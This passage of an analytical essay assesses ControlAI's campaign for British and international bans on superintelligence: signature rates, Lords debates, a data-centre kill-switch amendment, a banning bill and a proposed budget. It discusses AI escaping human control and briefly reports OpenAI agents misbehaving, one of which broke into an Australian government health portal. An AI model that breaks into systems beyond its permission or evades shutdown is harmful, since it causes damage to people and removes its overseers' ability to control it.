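At least nine signers of the February chatbot motion are also on ControlAI's list: four Greens, four members of Plaid Cymru and Labour's Rachael Maskell. This fits the critic's suspicion that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general and will sign most things against it. But the motion spread mainly within one party, with Liberal Democrats making up at least 22 of its 39 signers, while ControlAI's supporters range from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the Conservative Desmond Swayne. ControlAI's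 supporters also endorsed a claim about superintelligence, which is a much stranger thing for an MP to support than protecting children from chatbots.

The critic is right that 35 is not a remarkable number of MPs, but his comparison does not show that signatures on this subject are equally easy to get. His point about what the signers did afterwards is better supported. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that came out of ControlAI's briefings. Even if each came from a different supporter, that is about one in six supporters, close to the one in five the critic found in his tiny sample.

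### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a good result by the standards of British campaigning. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of their data and had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism. They conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history, and that giving it more money would be very cost-effective.

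They chose eight campaigns for variety. Two are of little use here, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The table shows the other six. The last column divides each total by the number of years and by the number of employees working on parliamentary advocacy, using lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Supporters | Time | Advocacy staff | Supporters per advocacy employee per year |
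|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | a specific climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | open letters against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 (informal) | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
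| Conservative Environment Network | broad environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | membership of parliamentary groups on development | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well, but Zero Hour may have done better, depending on whether Zero Hour had one advocate or two. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, but the period to 5 May 2026 is 17 months if counted from 1 December, or 18 if counted from November, when ControlAI says its briefings began. Using 17 or 18 months lowers ControlAI's rate slightly, to 28 or 29.

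A bigger problem is that lgonza's totals cover different kinds of lawmaker. Zero Hour's 246 supporters are all MPs or peers, while ControlAI's total includes members of devolved legislatures. If those members are left out as well, ControlAI's rate drops to 23, at the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Counting only MPs, Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years and ControlAI won 46 or 47 in 16 months. Both rates are about 35 a year, though ControlAI had more paid advocates. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in its one year.

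The figure for the Big Ask is probably too low. An early day motion lapses at the end of a parliamentary session, and the government announced the climate bill at the start of a new session, 18 months after the campaign began. If all 412 MPs had signed by then, the campaign gained about 275 MPs a year, or 14 to 27 per advocate. The Big Ask was also a far larger operation than ControlAI, with more than 100 organisations in its coalition and around 200,000 people writing letters.

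Counting only advocacy staff leaves out much of the work. Zero Hour has 75,000 registered supporters who pressure their MPs. ControlAI's three advisers are part of a staff of 9 to 15, some of whom run the advertising and mailing lists that support the briefings.

lgonza's best argument is that ControlAI's subject was so unfamiliar. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, and 61 per cent of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. By contrast, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. It takes more work to get a signature when the lawmaker has never heard of the problem.

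The issue's unfamiliarity also made it less risky for MPs to sign ControlAI's statement. The parties had no settled position on superintelligence for an MP to defy, and few constituents were likely to be angry about a signature. The 81 Conservative MPs who voted for an EU referendum in October 2011, against their party's instructions, took a far greater risk with their careers.

lgonza nevertheless rates ControlAI's request as "high", the same as Zero Hour's. This seems generous. Zero Hour asks lawmakers to back a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's supporters endorse regulation whose content they can imagine for themselves. One reader of Alfour's essay went further and called signing a vague statement a "fake" action, as opposed to passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. That is too harsh on a text that mentions extinction, given the advice ControlAI had received.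 But the reader is right that far more people would resist the law.

The comparison omits ControlAI's own deepfake campaign, which may be the most useful one to include. That campaign gained 64 endorsements in about six months, a rate of 128 a year, compared with 94 a year for the superintelligence statement. lgonza says ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it started in December 2024, but it had already approached the same legislatures about deepfakes. The July 2024 general election removed many MPs, but not the peers or devolved members. lgonza accepts that the figures cannot separate the merits of the plan from ControlAI's skill in carrying it out.

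Between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, the AI industry had at least 530 documented meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. lgonza presents this as a sign of how strong the opposition was, but concedes that the figures aren't directly comparable because ControlAI was mostly trying to meet backbenchers. Access to ministers still matters, though, because the campaign's supporters are asking for binding regulation, which normally has to come from a minister.

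## Whether support has turned into legislation, in Britain and abroad

The reader who called signatures "fake" political actions thought they come easily because a campaigner only has to catch a politician's attention and inform them to get a vague statement signed. Getting the politician to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money would require winning them over to a whole worldview. If that is right, ControlAI's success at briefings is weak evidence of how lawmakers would vote on a ban, and Alfour was wrong to skip persuasion.

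Alfour replied that this was easy to say now that the signatures existed and the laws did not. He asked what "real" meant, beyond "hard" or "not done yet". His plan sets out a sequence of increasingly difficult public acts, so people can test the objection by checking how far British lawmakers have progressed through it.

The next step after a lawmaker's signature is a public declaration. Miotti and colleagues count one whenever a lawmaker they have briefed gives a speech, article or interview that explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. Remarks about job losses or autonomous weapons don't count. They have counted 21 declarations in Britain. Debates, amendments and bills are even harder to secure, and ControlAI has contributed to all three.

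### Two debates in the House of Lords

The Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In both short debates, peers spoke for a few minutes each, a minister replied and nobody voted.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate, on 8 January. Hansard (2026) records him thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. These requests are very close to ControlAI's plan. He also cited Amodei's figure of 10–25 per cent as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", much the same overstatement that ControlAI made in its Bletchley campaign.

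Zac Goldsmith supported prohibiting superintelligence until people know how to control it. Baroness Ritchie said her understanding that no technical solution was in sight came from ControlAI's advisers. Baroness Kidron was instead worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers, and Baroness Bennett, who was sceptical of the hype about human-level AI, talked about power cuts and flood prediction.

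Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, was more direct on 29 January, when he asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and five favoured a moratorium or a ban, by a count of their speeches in Hansard (2026). Of the other five, Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

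Lord Markham made the fullest case against a pause. He noted that North Korea built nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and a state's resources, and other countries can see the work. He thought superintelligence would need less and be easier to hide, so a one-sided pause might hand it to a rogue state or a terrorist group. Goldsmith had partly answered this three weeks earlier by pointing out that governments could monitor the most advanced AI at several points, because it depends on chips that are made with scarce, specialised machines and housed in enormous data centres. Markham also assumed that whoever built superintelligence first would win, whereas ControlAI thinks they would lose control of it, along with everyone else.

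Ministers gave much the same answer in both debates. In the first, Lord Leong said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether that let the companies developing general AI avoid regulation, and Leong replied that the government was still deciding at what level to regulate. In the second debate, Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated the policy and declined to speculate about new laws. She did not say whether the government would consider a moratorium.

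Miotti and colleagues believe no other organisation had prompted a debate specifically on prohibiting superintelligence in a major country's parliament. Alfour's main critic was unimpressed, because the Lords has little power and debates five to ten issues every working day. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety group that does similar work, disagreed with him. ControlAI's part in the debates is at least much clearer than its part in the EU's AI Act, because both peers who opened the debates thanked ControlAI by name.

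### A kill switch for data centres

On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment in the House of Commons to a government bill on cyber security. According to lgonza, he drafted it with ControlAI's input.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services. The minister would then have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency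 exercises. Operators could have gone to the High Court for relief if the government closed their premises or switched off their systems for breaking these rules.

The amendment would require a government report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, covering systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the text gives superintelligence as an example of a dangerous system and doesn't really define it.

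The amendment would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. It applied only to Britain and covered hackers using AI as well as AI acting alone. In the speech ControlAI helped him prepare, Fairfax had told peers that superintelligent systems "would not allow us to pull the plug out". If he is right, a kill switch would mainly help against weaker systems. NC12 is therefore the kind of smaller step that Alfour's critic favoured, and ControlAI was willing to help write it.

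Eleven MPs joined Sobel: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. At most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the campaign statement were among these twelve.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons considered NC12 together with dozens of other amendments on 16 June. Most amendments in such a group never reach a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day. One was on a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 255 to 77 despite support from several parties. There is no sign that NC12 was added to the bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* includes a more modest amendment that Kidron and Clement-Jones have since proposed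 in the Lords to find out whether the bill covers generative AI at all.

### Sobel's bill and the September letter

Sobel has reached a later step in Alfour's sequence than any other British lawmaker. In December 2025 he complained in LabourList that the government had still not introduced the AI regulation promised in Labour's manifesto, and three months later he proposed NC12. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence outright.

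ControlAI wrote the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and give the state powers to monitor and control it. It would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence and have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill put the ban, ControlAI's central demand, before Parliament eighteen months after the group published its plan.

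Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills usually get no further. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and bills without its support share a few Fridays a year. Bills from MPs who won a place in a random draw take priority on those days, and if time runs out, a single MP can block a Ten Minute Rule bill by shouting "object".

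A backbench bill can still help a campaign. It turns a general demand into legal text that people can criticise and improve, gives other politicians something specific to support, and puts pressure on ministers to state a position.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement in 2027. Stan reports that the signers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

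The letter is the best evidence that supporters will sign more than vague statements. Its signers asked for a particular bill banning superintelligence, and they numbered about three-quarters of the milder campaign statement's Westminster supporters in May. Some signers may have joined since May, so the share of those earlier supporters who signed the letter could be lower. The letter was also a request rather than a vote, and signing it required little of them.

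The government refused. Stan reports that it did not consider the bill the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. These could resemble NC12 more than the ban, but the government did not commit to any.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs debated it that day, but the government's position had not changed by the end of the month.

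The government has yet to legislate on the most powerful AI, which even the milder campaign statement asks it to do. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister talked about a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee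 on the subject.

Some of this is close to what ControlAI's allies had wanted. Sobel had argued months earlier that AI safety should be part of the G20 presidency, and the September letter repeated the request. Self-improving AI is also one of the precursors to superintelligence that ControlAI's plan would prohibit.

The compact would not ban superintelligence, however. A company could promise human oversight, disclose its risks, submit to checks and keep building. ControlAI thinks nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, so in its view a rule that humans must stay in control should mean that nobody may build one. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). ControlAI wants the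 opposite order, with a few countries passing their own bans first and then pressing for a treaty.

No evidence shows that ControlAI caused the announcement, and Burnham had several other reasons to act. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the Australian prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A British parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September. A week before Burnham's announcement, the head of the United Nations called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*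 (November 2026). ControlAI's briefings may have made ministers and their colleagues more receptive, but the government could well have acted without them.

### Canada, the United States and Germany

Canada is ControlAI's best evidence that its method works outside Britain. Miotti and colleagues report that one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. lgonza gives a total of 100 after about nine months, or around 11 lawmakers a month, while each British adviser held about three meetings a month. The Canadian results support ControlAI's claim that junior staff can do this work, although the two totals suggest that the pace slowed.

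The briefings led to several hearings in the Canadian Parliament on the risks of AI. Miotti and two colleagues from ControlAI testified, as did a former OpenAI employee and representatives of other organisations worried about extinction. A hearing gives lawmakers more time to ask questions than peers have in a short debate, but neither obliges the government to act. lgonza says ControlAI's newer Canadian campaign is to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The British statement asks only for binding regulation, so adding together signatures from the two countries would combine support for different policies.

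In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026, with little more than one employee. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, while lgonza says nine. ControlAI now advertises more than 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff", a total that doesn't separate the two.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Penalties would run up to 20 years in prison. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. There is no evidence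 that ControlAI had any part in the bill.

ControlAI has also begun meeting politicians in Germany. lgonza mentions this work without giving any results.

### What $50 million a year would buy

ControlAI wants to repeat its British campaign on a much larger scale. Miotti and colleagues propose a yearly budget of about $50 million, a figure they say could reasonably be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. It would pay for:

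- About 18 people to brief members of Congress, and six more for legislators in a few important states.
- More than three times the present effort in Britain, and a campaign as large as the current British one in every other G7 country and the EU's institutions.
- Some $16 million of advertising, along with staff to run it.
- Organisers for local supporters, researchers to draft laws, and a small team to approach journalists and other public figures.

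An extra $5 million would put one or two people in many other countries, including most of the G20.

ControlAI thinks its American team could in principle meet every member of Congress within three to six months. Congress has 535 voting members, so each of the team's 18 advocates would have to meet five to ten a month. So far, ControlAI has managed roughly two to four a month per employee. It could easily reach every office if meetings with staff count, but it admits it does not know how often its advocates would meet the politicians themselves.

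At typical YouTube prices, $16 million of advertising would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. Near the bottom of that range, every American adult would see the advertisements about three times, but ControlAI thinks a person needs to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. It would therefore probably concentrate on a tenth of adults, who would see the advertisements about 30 times each. ControlAI also hopes to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to two million. About 2 per cent of subscribers currently act on a request to contact a lawmaker, so 40,000 people would respond each time if the rate held.

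The authors considered six things in giving this budget a 10 per cent chance of success. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast. Its estimates of costs and reach have to be accurate. It has to show that the approach works at this scale and keep raising money if a treaty takes more than a year. Superintelligence has to become one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. The governments that take up the ban have to understand why it matters, so that they don't settle for something ineffective. The major powers have to join and enforce the ban, or the countries supporting it have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

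If all six are necessary, a 10 per cent chance overall means each has, on average, about a two-in-three chance once the earlier ones have happened. That seems high for the fourth. Advertising that reaches a tenth of American adults would not make superintelligence a top-ten issue unless news coverage, events and conversation raised concern more than the advertising did.

The last two depend on governments, and ControlAI has much less experience with them than with legislators. Its British campaign has produced signatures, debates and a bill, but the government has refused the ban. Copying that campaign in the other six G7 countries might produce the same results there. Miotti and colleagues seem aware of this, because they would spend more of the extra British money on bills, amendments and meetings with the executive. ControlAI has had hardly any recorded meetings with ministers, so most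 of its work with the executive would be new.
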